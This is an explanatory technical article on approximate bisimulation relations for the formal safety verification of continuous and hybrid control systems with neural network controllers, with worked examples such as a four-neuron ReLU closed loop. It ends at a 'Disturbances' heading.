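# Approximate bisimulation for the safety verification of continuous systems with neural network controllers

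## The safety question and the idea of an abstraction

Approximate bisimulation is a relation between two dynamical systems whose observed outputs start close together and stay close together. One of its main uses is safety verification, which means proving mathematically that a system never enters a dangerous condition. The system to be verified, called the concrete system, is often too hard to analyse directly because its state consists of real numbers, sometimes many of them, and its controller may be a neural network. An engineer can instead analyse a simpler model, called the abstraction, and apply the result to the concrete system. This requires a proof that the two systems behave alike, and approximate bisimulation is one precise definition of "alike" that suits systems with real-valued outputs.

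### Plant, controller and unsafe set

A control system consists of a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical process under control, for example a vehicle, and its state x lists the quantities that determine what happens next, such as position and speed. The controller reads the state and computes an input u, such as a braking force. In discrete time, the plant follows x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)). With a controller u = g(x), the plant and controller together form the closed loop x(k+1) = F(x(k), g(x(k))), which has no free input.

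The function g may be a short formula or a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) sets up the safety question for the neural case with a set of allowed initial states and an unsafe set that does not overlap it. Each initial state generates a trajectory, the sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), ..., and the closed loop is safe if no trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a bounded version, in which trajectories run only up to a fixed step T, the unsafe set may differ from step to step (which is useful for a moving obstacle), and the model allows perturbations from a stated set. A proof up to step T is usually easier to get, but it is weaker because it does not cover later steps.

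Most people would first try running the closed loop from many initial states. A single unsafe run proves the loop unsafe, but safe runs leave the question open, because the initial set usually contains infinitely many points and they can't all be tested.

Simulating a system from sampled initial states can miss a safety violation. One example is the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) with initial set [0, 1] and unsafe set [600.1, 601], run from the 1,001 evenly spaced initial states 0, 0.001, 0.002, …, 1. Through step nine, no state exceeds 512. At step ten, the sampled states are multiples of 1.024, and the unsafe set lies between two consecutive ones, 600.064 and 601.088. All later sampled states are also multiples of 1.024, so none of the 1,001 runs ever enters the unsafe set. But the initial state 0.5865, which was not sampled, enters it at step ten, when it reaches 600.576.

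Denser sampling would catch this one, but in this system the gap between neighbouring samples doubles with every step, so a longer horizon needs far more runs. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) raises the same objection to simulation-based methods in general, that they approximate the set of reachable states only probabilistically and that the number of samples they need grows quickly with the horizon. Statistical methods scale better, but their guarantees are weaker. Conformal prediction, for example, uses recorded runs to compute a region that should contain new runs with a chosen probability. It assumes that the recorded and new runs are exchangeable (roughly, that they come from the same distribution in no particular order), and data from a feedback loop often violate that assumption.

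### Transition systems

A proof has to cover all trajectories at once. If it is to go by way of a simpler model, it also needs a vocabulary that fits both a differential equation and a finite diagram of states and arrows. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, use labelled transition systems for this. A transition system T consists of

- a set of states, finite or infinite;
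- a set of labels;
- a transition relation, where q —σ→ q′ means that the system can move from state q to state q′ under the label σ;
- a set of initial states;
- a set of observations, with a map that assigns one observation to each state.

The observations are the outputs, the part of the state that matters for the question. For a vehicle, the state might include the speed and engine temperature, while the output is only the position. Girard and Pappas assume that every state has at least one outgoing transition, so every run can continue. They call a system "deterministic" if it has a single initial state and each state has at most one successor per label. A closed loop with an interval of initial states therefore counts as nondeterministic, even if its equation determines every next state.

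The reachable set, Reach(T), is the set of all outputs that T can produce from its initial states. The unsafe set is also a set of outputs, so the safety question is whether the two sets intersect.

A differential equation fits this format if we take the points of ℝⁿ as states and the durations t ≥ 0 as labels. The transition x —t→ x′ exists exactly when some solution starts at x and reaches x′ after time t. For dx/dt = −x, the state 1 has a transition with label 0.5 to e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and another with label 2 to e^(−2) ≈ 0.135. The construction also works for a differential inclusion, where the derivative may take any value in a set F(x), for instance because of an unknown wind. A state can then have many successors under the same label, because different disturbances can lead to different states.

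Since every duration is a label, the state at any instant of a run is one transition away from the start, and the reachable set includes all of these states. If an engineer keeps only one label, such as a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, the transition system describes the state only at multiples of 0.1 seconds. A safety proof for that system does not rule out a brief visit to the unsafe set between samples. A discrete-time system has no states between steps, so it needs only one label, "one step".

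### Exact simulation and bisimulation

Let T₁ and T₂ be transition systems with the same labels and the same observations. A relation R, meaning a set of pairs (q₁, q₂) with q₁ from T₁ and q₂ from T₂, is a simulation relation of T₁ by T₂ if every pair in R satisfies two clauses:

1. q₁ and q₂ have the same observation.
2. For every transition q₁ —σ→ q₁′ there is a transition q₂ —σ→ q₂′ such that (q₁′, q₂′) is again in R.

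T₂ simulates T₁ if, in addition, R pairs each initial state of T₁ with some initial state of T₂. A bisimulation relation also satisfies a third clause, which swaps the roles in the second and requires that T₁ can match every transition of T₂. The two systems are bisimilar if R also pairs each initial state of either system with some initial state of the other.

For example, a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and outputs the parity of its count can be abstracted to a system with two alternating states, "even" and "odd". If both systems start in an even state, the relation that pairs 0 and 2 with "even", and 1 and 3 with "odd", is a bisimulation, because the outputs agree on every pair and one step from any pair leads to another pair in the relation. A counter that ran through all the natural numbers would have the same abstraction, so in this case a finite system reproduces the output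 of an infinite one exactly.

The difference between simulation in one direction and simulation in both shows up when a system has a choice of next state. Suppose system A starts in a state with output 0 and moves to one of two states, both with output 1. The first leads only to output 2 and the second only to output 3, and the system then stays at the output it has reached. System B also starts at output 0, but it has a single state with output 1, which can lead to either 2 or 3. The two systems produce the same output sequences. B simulates A, because B's middle state allows it to match A whether A goes on to 2 or 3. But A doesn't simulate B, because when B moves to its middle state, A has to move to one of its own two, and from there it can match only one of B's possible next moves.

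This difference hardly matters for safety. A and B have the same reachable set {0, 1, 2, 3}, so they are either both safe or both unsafe, whether or not they are bisimilar. The safety question requires only an inclusion between reachable sets. If T₂ simulates T₁, then Reach(T₁) lies inside Reach(T₂), so T₁ is safe if T₂ is safe. A relation between states is a stronger condition than this inclusion, but Girard and Pappas justify it on computational grounds. Comparing all the output sequences of two systems is demanding for finite systems and infeasible for most infinite ones, whereas an algorithm can check a simulation relation between finite systems in polynomial time. The check is local because it takes one pair of states and one transition at a time and tests whether the successors are still in R.

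This local check is the oldest part of the idea. In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, Milner (1971) sought to show when two programs carry out the same algorithm while storing their data differently. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) traces the idea to a handwritten memo of 1970, in which Milner compares a real program that works on arrays of characters with an "ideal" one that works on lists. The ideal program is easier to reason about, and if the real one simulates it, a proof that the ideal program is correct also applies to the real one. An engineer with a neural network controller and a simpler model similarly wants to verify the simpler model and apply the result to the real system.

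In 1981 Park, in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, defined the two-way version for finite automata and introduced the verb "bisimulates". He also gave two nondeterministic automata with a simulation in only one direction. Park writes that M simulates M′ when M′ can match the moves of M, which is the reverse of today's usage. According to Sangiorgi's *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011), modal logicians and set theorists arrived at bisimulation at roughly the same time as computer scientists.

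Control theorists took longer to pick it up. They had their own notion of when two state-space models are equivalent, and van der Schaft (2004), in *Equivalence of dynamical systems by bisimulation*, remarks that the two fields had developed rather independently. Pappas and co-authors brought bisimulation to continuous systems in a series of papers that includes *Bisimilar linear systems* (2004). Their focus was on the relation between a system and a projection of it with fewer state variables. Van der Schaft generalised this to any two linear systems of the form

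dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gd, y = Cx,

where u is an input that both systems share, y is the output and d is a disturbance. The disturbance plays the part that choice plays in systems A and B above. In this setting a bisimulation relation is a linear subspace R of pairs (x₁, x₂). From any pair in R and under the same input u, every disturbance d₁ of the first system must have an answering disturbance d₂ of the second that keeps the pair in R and the outputs equal for all later time, and the other way round. Van der Schaft shows that this comes down to a few conditions on the matrices, which one can check with linear algebra.

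### Why exact equality is too strict

One of those conditions is that C₁x₁ = C₂x₂ for every pair in R. Take two systems without inputs or disturbances, dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = −1.01x₂, each with its state as its output. Since the outputs must be equal, R can contain only pairs of the form (x, x). From the pair (1, 1), the first state falls at rate 1 and the second at rate 1.01, so the pair leaves R at once. The same happens from every pair except (0, 0), which is therefore the only pair an exact bisimulation relation can contain. Yet if both systems start at 1, their outputs e^(−t) and e^(−1.01t) never differ by more than 0.0037. Hardly anybody knows a physical coefficient to within one per cent, so an equivalence that fails over such a small difference is of little use for physical models.

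Exact bisimulation is even more restrictive for finite abstractions. Related states must have identical outputs, so if the concrete system's output ranges over an interval, an exact abstraction needs at least one state for every real number in that interval. Exact bisimulation has reduced some infinite systems to finite ones, and Girard and Pappas cite timed and hybrid systems as examples (hybrid systems mix continuous motion with discrete switching). But a finite abstraction is possible only when the output takes finitely many values, as it does for the parity counter but not for distance to an obstacle.

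Researchers have nevertheless verified neural controllers through discrete abstractions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes 2019 work by Sun and colleagues on a simulated quadrotor that flies in two dimensions with a laser scanner and a neural network controller. They assumed linear dynamics and verified the closed loop on a discrete model. The survey calls the assumption that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases", and adds that the number of discrete states tends to explode.

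The first of these objections is much weaker once the abstraction comes with a stated error. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes formal abstraction as approximating the given model by one that a computer can handle, quantifying the distance between the two, and adjusting the safety requirement by that distance. Approximate bisimulation does this by letting the outputs of related states differ by up to a fixed margin, and *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) presents such relations as a relaxation of exact ones. The objection about the number of states is harder to answer, and it applies directly to a grid over a continuous state space.

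### A closed loop small enough to work by hand

The example for the rest of the discussion has one state variable and four neurons. The plant is

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with x in [−2, 2],

and the output is the state itself. The controller is a ReLU network. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. Each unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and applies ReLU to the result. The units sit in layers, each feeding the next, and the last step is again a weighted sum. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the whole network is a single linear formula plus a constant, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. Controllers in practice can have hundreds of units or many more. This one has a single layer of four:

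g(x) = −0.8·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x−1) + 0.8·ReLU(−x) − 0.2·ReLU(−x−1).

The units switch at 0, 1, 0 and −1. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x for any x, the first and third terms add up to −0.8x on both sides of zero, so there is no kink there. Between −1 and 1 the other two units output zero, so the controller applies u = −0.8x and the next state is x − 0.8x = 0.2x.

Above 1 the second unit switches on and weakens the correction: u = −0.8x + 0.2(x − 1) = −0.6x − 0.2, which makes the next state 0.4x − 0.2. Below −1 the fourth unit does the same with the signs reversed, so that u = −0.8x − 0.2(−x − 1) = −0.6x + 0.2. Writing f(x) = x + g(x) for the closed loop, x(k+1) = f(x(k)) with

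| Range of x | Input u = g(x) | Next state f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 ≤ x < −1 | −0.6x + 0.2 | 0.4x + 0.2 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −0.8x | 0.2x |
| 1 < x ≤ 2 | −0.6x − 0.2 | 0.4x − 0.2 |

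## Stating the relation between system and abstraction

Between −1 and 1, the closed loop in the table above multiplies the state by 0.2, so an obvious candidate for its abstraction is the linear system z(k+1) = 0.2z(k), with the state as its output. Suppose that both systems can start anywhere in [−2, 2]. They are not exactly bisimilar, because from the state 2 the closed loop moves to 0.6 and the linear system to 0.4. But their outputs always stay close, so the two systems can still be related if the relation allows a stated error.

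### The definitions

Girard and Pappas start by putting a metric d on the set of observations, so that any two outputs have a distance. For outputs that are real numbers, this can be d(y₁, y₂) = |y₁ − y₂|. Let T₁ and T₂ be transition systems with the same labels and the same observations, and let ε ≥ 0 be the precision. A relation R between their states is an ε-approximate simulation relation of T₁ by T₂ if every pair (q₁, q₂) in R satisfies two clauses:

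1. The outputs of q₁ and q₂ are at most ε apart.
2. For every transition q₁ —σ→ q₁′ there is a transition q₂ —σ→ q₂′ such that (q₁′, q₂′) is again in R.

For an ε-approximate bisimulation relation, T₁ must also be able to match every transition of T₂ in the same way.

The approximate definition differs from the exact one only in its first clause. The two are equivalent when ε = 0, because a metric is zero only between equal outputs.

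The second clause requires the pair of successors to be in R, which is a stronger condition than having close outputs. In the system x(k+1) = 2x(k), for example, the states 0 and 0.1 have outputs only 0.1 apart, but the gap doubles at every step. If T₁ and T₂ are both copies of this system, no relation with a fixed ε can contain the pair (0, 0.1). Since the successors of a pair in R are also in R, the first clause applies to them too, and then to their successors. *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (Girard, Julius and Pappas, 2007) uses this to prove by induction that every run of T₁ has a corresponding run of T₂ with the same labels and with outputs within ε at every step.

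The empty relation satisfies the clauses because it contains no pairs, so the definitions add a separate requirement on initial states. T₂ approximately simulates T₁ with precision ε if some ε-approximate simulation relation pairs every initial state of T₁ with an initial state of T₂. The two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if some ε-approximate bisimulation relation pairs every initial state of each system with an initial state of the other.

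The closed loop and the linear system are approximately bisimilar with precision 0.2. A suitable R contains all pairs (x, x) with x in [−2, 2], and all pairs (x, z) where both states are in [−1, 1] and at most 0.2 apart. Every initial state then has a partner, namely itself. To check the other clauses:

- From a pair (x, x) with |x| ≤ 1, both systems move to 0.2x.
- From a pair (x, x) with 1 < x ≤ 2, the closed loop moves to 0.4x − 0.2 and the linear system to 0.2x. Both new states are in [−1, 1], and they differ by 0.2x − 0.2, which is at most 0.2. Negative states work the same way.
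- From a pair (x, z) in [−1, 1], the next states are 0.2x and 0.2z, so the gap shrinks to a fifth.

No smaller ε is possible. If the closed loop starts at 2, its next state is 0.6, while the linear system can't be above 0.4 after one step from any state in [−2, 2].

### Errors along a chain of abstractions

Exact bisimilarity is transitive, so if T₁ is bisimilar to T₂ and T₂ to T₃, then T₁ is bisimilar to T₃. This fails for approximate bisimilarity with a fixed precision ε > 0. For example, if the outputs of three systems stay at 0, 1 and 2 forever, the first and second are approximately bisimilar with precision 1, and so are the second and third, but the first and third need a precision of at least 2.

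When two approximate bisimulations are composed, their errors add. Suppose R₁₂ relates T₁ to T₂ with precision ε, and R₂₃ relates T₂ to T₃ with precision ε′. Girard and Pappas pair a state q₁ of T₁ with a state q₃ of T₃ whenever some state q₂ of T₂ is related to both. By the triangle inequality, the outputs of q₁ and q₃ are at most ε + ε′ apart. T₂ can match any move from q₁, T₃ can match that move in turn, and the new states again have a common partner in T₂. So if an engineer replaces a closed loop with a smaller model at precision 0.05, and the smaller model with a finite one at precision 0.1, the finite model approximates the original with precision 0.15. The true error can be smaller than this bound because the two errors may cancel.

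Calling two systems "approximately bisimilar" means little without stating the precision ε. Requiring only that some finite precision exists makes the relation transitive again, but far too easy to satisfy. For example, any two discrete-time closed loops whose outputs stay in [−2, 2] are approximately bisimilar with precision 4.

### Four distances between systems

The smallest workable precision is itself a measure of how far apart two systems are (strictly an infimum, since the smallest value need not be attained). Girard and Pappas place it in a family of four distances from T₁ to T₂:

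- The reachability distance is the largest distance from an output in Reach(T₁) to the nearest output in Reach(T₂).
- The language distance compares whole runs. The gap between two runs with the same labels is the largest distance between their outputs at any step. For each run of T₁ one takes the run of T₂ with the smallest gap, and the language distance is the gap for the worst run of T₁.
- The simulation distance is the smallest ε with which T₂ approximately simulates T₁.
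- The bisimulation distance is the smallest ε with which the two systems are approximately bisimilar.

Each distance in the list is at most the next one, because two runs that stay close have close outputs at each step, a simulation relation gives a close run for every run, and every bisimulation relation is also a simulation relation. The first three distances are directed, so the distance from T₁ to T₂ may differ from the distance from T₂ to T₁. The reachability and language distances also have symmetric versions, each defined as the larger of the two directed distances, and these are also at most the bisimulation distance.

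*Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems* (Girard, 2013) gives a small example with three systems. The first two follow the pattern of systems B and A above, with final outputs 2 and 4. The one like B is called "late" here because it chooses at the last moment, and the one like A is called "early". The third, "middle", outputs 0, 1 and 3 and has no choice. Each system is assumed to stay at its last output. The table also includes the linear abstraction from above and a pair of systems that alternate between 0 and 1.

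| From | To | Reachability | Language | Simulation | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| late | early | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| late | middle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| closed loop | linear system | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The bisimulation distance between "late" and "middle" is smaller than that between "late" and "early", even though "early" has exactly the same runs as "late" and "middle" never outputs 2 or 4. This is because "early" can commit to the wrong branch and end up 2 away from "late".

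The distinctions largely disappear without such choices. For deterministic systems, Girard and Pappas prove that the directed language and simulation distances are equal, and that the symmetric language distance equals the bisimulation distance. The reachability distance can still be smaller, as in the first row. The equalities also hold for two discrete-time closed loops with intervals of initial states, although these don't count as deterministic. Each initial state determines a single run, so matching runs only requires matching initial states. The difference between the distances matters when a disturbance acts on the plant or when the abstraction has several possible successors for one state.

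Safety verification needs only the reachability distance from the concrete system to the abstraction, the smallest of the four distances. But computing it directly requires Reach(T₁), the set that the abstraction is meant to make unnecessary. Girard and Pappas call the exact computation impossible for most infinite systems and extremely difficult for most finite ones. The language distance is hardly easier to compute because, as Girard points out, the best match for a run may depend on the whole run. With a simulation relation, one can choose the match one transition at a time.

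For finite systems, this gives a simple algorithm that starts with all pairs of states whose outputs are at most ε apart. In each round, it deletes every pair (q₁, q₂) where q₁ has a transition that q₂ can't match with one that leads to a remaining pair, and it stops when nothing changes. The remaining pairs form the largest ε-approximate simulation relation, and the last step is to check that every initial state of the first system is still paired with an initial state of the second. For "late" and "early" with ε = 1, the first round deletes both pairs of states with output 1, because "late" can go on to 2 or 4 and neither state of "early" can match both transitions. The second round deletes the pair of initial states. With ε = 2, these pairs all remain, which confirms the value in the table.

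The same computation can produce the distance itself. It assigns to each pair of states a number b, the smallest function that satisfies

b(q₁, q₂) = max{ d(y₁, y₂), sup inf b(q₁′, q₂′) },

where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of q₁ and q₂. The supremum runs over the transitions of q₁, and the infimum over the transitions of q₂ with the same label. This is the value of a game in which one player moves T₁ to drive the outputs apart and the other moves T₂ to keep them together. The pair is in the largest ε-approximate simulation relation exactly when b(q₁, q₂) ≤ ε. Girard and Pappas call b the branching distance, a term from earlier work on finite systems, for which the iteration ends after polynomially many steps. For infinite systems it may never end, and one then looks for a function that bounds b from above, called a simulation or bisimulation function.

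The stronger distances can overstate the danger. "Late" and "early" are equally safe for every unsafe set, but an engineer who relies on the simulation distance would demand a margin of 2 between them.

### Composition

The stronger distances (language, simulation and bisimulation) also work for systems made of parts. Girard and Pappas consider two systems that run side by side and take transitions with shared labels together, with the pair of their outputs as the output of the whole. If each part has an approximation, then the approximations running side by side approximate the whole. If the distance between pairs of outputs is the sum of the two component distances, the errors of the parts add up, and if it is the larger of the two, the error of the whole is the larger of the parts' errors.

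The result fails for the reachability distance. Suppose two robots both alternate between positions 0 and 1, starting at 0, so that they collide at every step. If we replace the first robot with a model that alternates in the same way but starts at 1, the model visits the same positions as the robot, so the reachability distance between them is 0. But the model and the second robot are never in the same place, so an engineer who relied on this distance would wrongly conclude that the two robots never collide. The language distance between the first robot and its model is 1, which is large enough to account for the error.

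In this kind of composition, the parts share only labels. A plant and its controller are more closely connected because each one's output is the other's input, so an error in one changes the input of the other. Some of the variants below deal with this.

### Tolerance on time and on inputs

Girard and colleagues extend approximate simulation to hybrid systems by changing only the metric. An output consists of a discrete mode (such as "heater on") and a vector of real numbers, and two outputs in different modes are infinitely far apart. Related states must therefore always be in the same mode. Waiting times are labels, and labels must match, so the abstraction must also switch at exactly the same moment as the concrete system. This requirement is strict for a system with a clock or a communication delay.

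*Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems* (Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues, 2008) relaxes the requirement that labels match exactly by also introducing a distance between labels. In the second clause of its definition, T₂ may match a transition labelled σ with one labelled σ′, as long as σ and σ′ are at most h apart (the paper uses other letters for the tolerances). If the labels are durations, h is a tolerance on timing. Along a chain of abstractions, the timing tolerances add just as the output tolerances do.

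The reachable sets still lie within ε of each other for every h, so the timing tolerance does not weaken the safety guarantee for a fixed unsafe set. It does matter if the unsafe set moves, as it would for another vehicle, because reaching a position at the wrong time can then cause a collision.

Julius and colleagues also prove that with unlimited timing tolerance, T₂ approximately simulates T₁ with precision ε exactly when the reachability distance from T₁ to T₂ is at most ε. This depends on their transition system, in which a transition labelled t can lead to anything the system reaches at time t from some initial state. The equivalence fails if transitions have to continue from the current state. For example, a system that goes from 0 to 1 and back has the same reachable set as one that goes from 0 to 1 and stays there, but the second can't follow the first back to 0, however much time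 it has.

Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP*, use a similar relation for a programming language that combines differential equations with communicating processes. A waiting time of d can match any waiting time within h of d, an instantaneous action can match only another instantaneous action, and the matching system may take internal steps before and after. They turn a control model into a program by replacing the differential equations with discrete steps, and prove that the result is approximately bisimilar to the original, provided that the original satisfies a stability condition and is safe with some margin.

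The feedback problem calls for a tolerance on inputs. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (Belamfedel Alaoui, Saharsh and colleagues, 2022) splits each subsystem's inputs into external inputs and internal inputs, which are the outputs of its neighbours. Replacing a neighbour with an abstraction shifts the internal inputs by up to the abstraction's error, so requiring equal inputs no longer makes sense. The second clause of its definition therefore lets T₂ match a transition of T₁ using inputs that differ by up to μ. Setting μ = 0 essentially gives the definition of Girard and Pappas, and μ = ∞ gives an earlier one by Tabuada, which puts no condition on the inputs.

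*Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) extends this to systems with random noise and tests it on temperature control in buildings with six to fourteen rooms arranged in a ring. The standard method, which abstracts the whole building at once, failed to converge beyond ten rooms. Combining one abstraction per room was much faster for all but the smallest rings.

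### Relations for designing a controller

So far the question has been whether a given system is safe. To design a controller on the abstraction and use it on the concrete system, the second clause must treat inputs and disturbances differently, because the controller chooses the input but not the disturbance. In its second clause, an approximate alternating simulation relation requires that for every input of the abstraction there is an input of the concrete system such that, for every successor the concrete system may then have, the abstraction has a successor that keeps the pair in R. The ordinary clause lets the matching system pick its input and successor together.

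Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, credit Alur and co-authors with proving in 1998 that an alternating simulation relation is enough to turn any controller for the abstraction into a valid one for the concrete system. However, deriving the concrete controller can require a lot of computation. In 2016 Reissig and co-authors proposed a stronger condition, the feedback refinement relation. It lets the concrete controller round the measured state to an abstract state and apply the input chosen for that state, but it allows only piecewise constant controllers.

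A trained neural network is a fixed controller, so its closed loop has no free input and a safety proof does not need an alternating relation. One direction of the relation is also enough for safety, as in the exact case. Saharsh and colleagues want both directions because, with only one, a controller may exist for the concrete system even when a search finds that none works for the abstraction.

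### Relations for random systems

With random noise, a state and an input determine only a probability distribution over next states. The survey *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes* (Abate, 2011) distinguishes two ways to compare such systems. The first compares the distributions directly. It requires that, from related states and under the same input, the probabilities of moving into corresponding sets of related states differ by at most ε. This ε bounds the difference between probabilities and does not limit how far apart the outputs are. The second compares trajectories, which is closer to what a safety proof needs.

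Saharsh and colleagues keep ε as a bound on the output distance and μ as the tolerance on inputs, and add a third number, ϱ. Their changed clause requires that the two next states can be drawn jointly, without altering the distribution of either, so that the new pair is in R with probability at least 1 − ϱ. Such a joint draw is called a coupling. When relations are chained, all three numbers add up. The paper uses this to go from the noisy system to a noise-free version and then to a finite one.

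The probability ϱ applies to a single step, so over N steps the clause guarantees only a probability of (1 − ϱ)^N that the pair stays in R throughout. With ϱ = 0.001, that is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000, so a positive ϱ is of no use for a proof that covers unlimited time.

When comparing the noisy system with its noise-free version, Saharsh and colleagues avoid this by setting ϱ to 0 and changing the first clause instead. The changed clause bounds an average, E[d^q]^(1/q) ≤ ε, where d is the distance between the outputs and q is a chosen whole number. In a single run, the outputs can still differ by more than ε. By Markov's inequality, if q = 2 and ε = 0.1, the outputs have at most a 4 per cent chance of being 0.5 or more apart at any given step.

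## When safety of the abstraction implies safety of the system

If an abstraction T₂ approximately simulates the concrete system T₁ with precision ε, then every run of T₁ has a matching run of T₂. Every output in Reach(T₁) is therefore at most ε away from some output in Reach(T₂).

To prove it, take any output y₁ in Reach(T₁). Some run of T₁ leads from an initial state to y₁, and T₂ has a matching run whose outputs stay within ε of the first run's at every step. The last output of the matching run is therefore in Reach(T₂) and at most ε from y₁.

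If the gap between Reach(T₂) and the unsafe set is larger than ε, then T₁ is safe, because every output of T₁ is within ε of an output of T₂ and so lies outside the unsafe set. Girard and Pappas require the gap to be strictly larger than ε because at exactly ε, T₁ might touch the unsafe set.

The proof only requires T₂ to match the moves of T₁, so the abstraction may have behaviour that the concrete system lacks. This can cause a false alarm but never a false proof of safety. If instead we only know that T₁ can match the moves of T₂, safety of the abstraction does not imply safety of the system. For example, if a vehicle can turn left or right and its abstraction only turns left, the vehicle can match every move of the abstraction exactly, but only the vehicle can hit an obstacle on the right.

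The opposite direction is useful for proving that a system is unsafe. If T₁ can also match every move of T₂, the same argument with the roles swapped shows that every output of the abstraction is within ε of some output of the concrete system. Julius and colleagues prove both bounds for approximately bisimilar systems. So if the abstraction reaches an output y₂, and every output within ε of y₂ is unsafe, not just y₂ itself, then the concrete system reaches an unsafe output too.

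### Safe, unsafe or undecided

Suppose that the abstraction can reach exactly the outputs in [0.2, 1.4] and is approximately bisimilar to the concrete system with ε = 0.1. What we can conclude about the concrete system's safety depends on where the unsafe set begins.

| Unsafe set | Comparison with the abstraction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 1.6 | The gap from 1.4 is 0.2, more than ε | Safe |
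| y ≥ 1.45 | The gap from 1.4 is 0.05, less than ε | Undecided |
| y ≥ 1.2 | The abstraction reaches 1.4, and all of [1.3, 1.5] is unsafe | Unsafe |

The highest output of the concrete system is between 1.3 and 1.5. If the unsafe set is y ≥ c, the system is therefore safe for c above 1.5 and unsafe for c up to 1.3, but its safety is undetermined for values in between. With c = 1.35, for example, the abstraction enters the unsafe set, but the output of the concrete system might never exceed 1.3.

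Many tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the abstraction's reachable set and may be larger. If [0.2, 1.4] is an over-approximation, the "safe" verdict still holds, but the "unsafe" verdict doesn't, because the abstraction may never reach 1.4.

After an undecided result, an engineer can build a more precise abstraction and try again, as *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* recommends. Girard and Pappas did this with a linear system of 100 state variables. Their first abstraction had six variables and kept only the unstable part of the system, meaning the directions in which the state can grow. The result was undecided, although the system was safe. They then proved it safe with an abstraction of ten variables. Trying both abstractions was still about ten times faster than analysing the full system. They took less than one second and about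 four seconds, including the computation of the error bound, while computing the reachable set of the full system took 51 seconds.

If the unsafe set had been further away, the six-variable abstraction might have been enough. Girard and Pappas conclude that the more robustly safe a system is, the easier it is to verify, because a crude abstraction can suffice when the system stays far from the unsafe set.

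### What the relation has to cover

The theorem assumes that R pairs every initial state of the concrete system with an initial state of the abstraction, and closeness alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the closed loop with the four-neuron controller starts in [1, 2] and the linear abstraction z(k+1) = 0.2z(k) starts in [1.2, 1.8]. Every initial state of the closed loop is within 0.2 of an initial state of the abstraction. But the only one within 0.2 of 2 is 1.8, and after one step from these states the two systems are at 0.6 and 0.36. These are 0.24 apart, so no relation with precision 0.2 can contain the pair (2, 1.8).

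An engineer who overlooked this could get a false proof. Suppose the unsafe set is [0.58, 0.62]. The closed loop enters it by going from 2 to 0.6 in one step. But the abstraction's outputs are in [1.2, 1.8] at the start, in [0.24, 0.36] after one step, and lower after that. They are all at least 0.22 away from the unsafe set, so it would seem unreachable at ε = 0.2.

R also has to remain valid wherever the trajectories go. Error bounds usually hold only on a bounded region, just as the formulas for this closed loop hold only on [−2, 2]. Trajectories that start in this region stay there, since one step takes every state in [−2, 2] into [−0.6, 0.6]. Other systems need a proof that trajectories don't leave the region.

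If the output is the whole state, the abstraction can help prove that the concrete state stays in the region where the error bound holds. Suppose this region contains every point within ε of the abstraction's reachable set, and the bound holds for one step from any related pair in the region. Then the next concrete state is within ε of a state the abstraction reaches, so it is also in the region, and the argument repeats at the next step.

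The outputs must include every quantity in the safety requirement. If a vehicle model outputs only position, ε bounds the error in position but not in speed, so a safe abstraction does not prove that the vehicle obeys a speed limit. The error and the safety margin must also be measured with the same distance metric. If ε = 0.1 bounds the error in each of two coordinates separately, the straight-line error can be as large as 0.1·√2 ≈ 0.141, and a straight-line margin must exceed that.

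### Between samples and beyond the horizon

A relation between sampled systems bounds the outputs only at the sampling instants. Bounding them between samples also requires a limit on how fast the concrete system's output can change. If the sampling period is 0.1, every instant between two samples is within 0.05 of the nearer one. With a speed of at most 1, the output is then within 0.05 of a sampled output, so the required margin grows from ε to ε + 0.05. In general, a speed limit v and a period τ add vτ/2 to the margin.

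In the example with three verdicts, the margin becomes 0.15, and the verdict for y ≥ 1.6 is still "safe" because its gap is 0.2. For an unsafe set y ≥ 1.53, the gap is 0.13, which is enough to prove safety at the sampling instants but not between them. An "unsafe" verdict doesn't need this correction, because the outputs at the sampling instants are real outputs.

The theorem proves safety for unlimited time only if the relation and the abstraction's reachable set both cover unlimited time. If a tool computes the abstraction's outputs for 50 steps, the proof covers only those steps. The relation may also hold for only a limited number of steps. In the system x(k+1) = 2x(k), the distance between two states doubles at each step. If they start 0.001 apart, ε = 0.032 is a valid precision for five steps, but no fixed ε is valid forever.

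A bounded horizon also permits a more precise, step-by-step comparison. If the label is "one step", matching runs have the same number of steps, so the system's output at step k is within ε of an output the abstraction can produce at step k. An engineer can then check each step against that step's unsafe set. For example, a vehicle that crosses a junction at step three is safe from an obstacle that arrives at step eight, even though their paths overlap.

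### Disturbances

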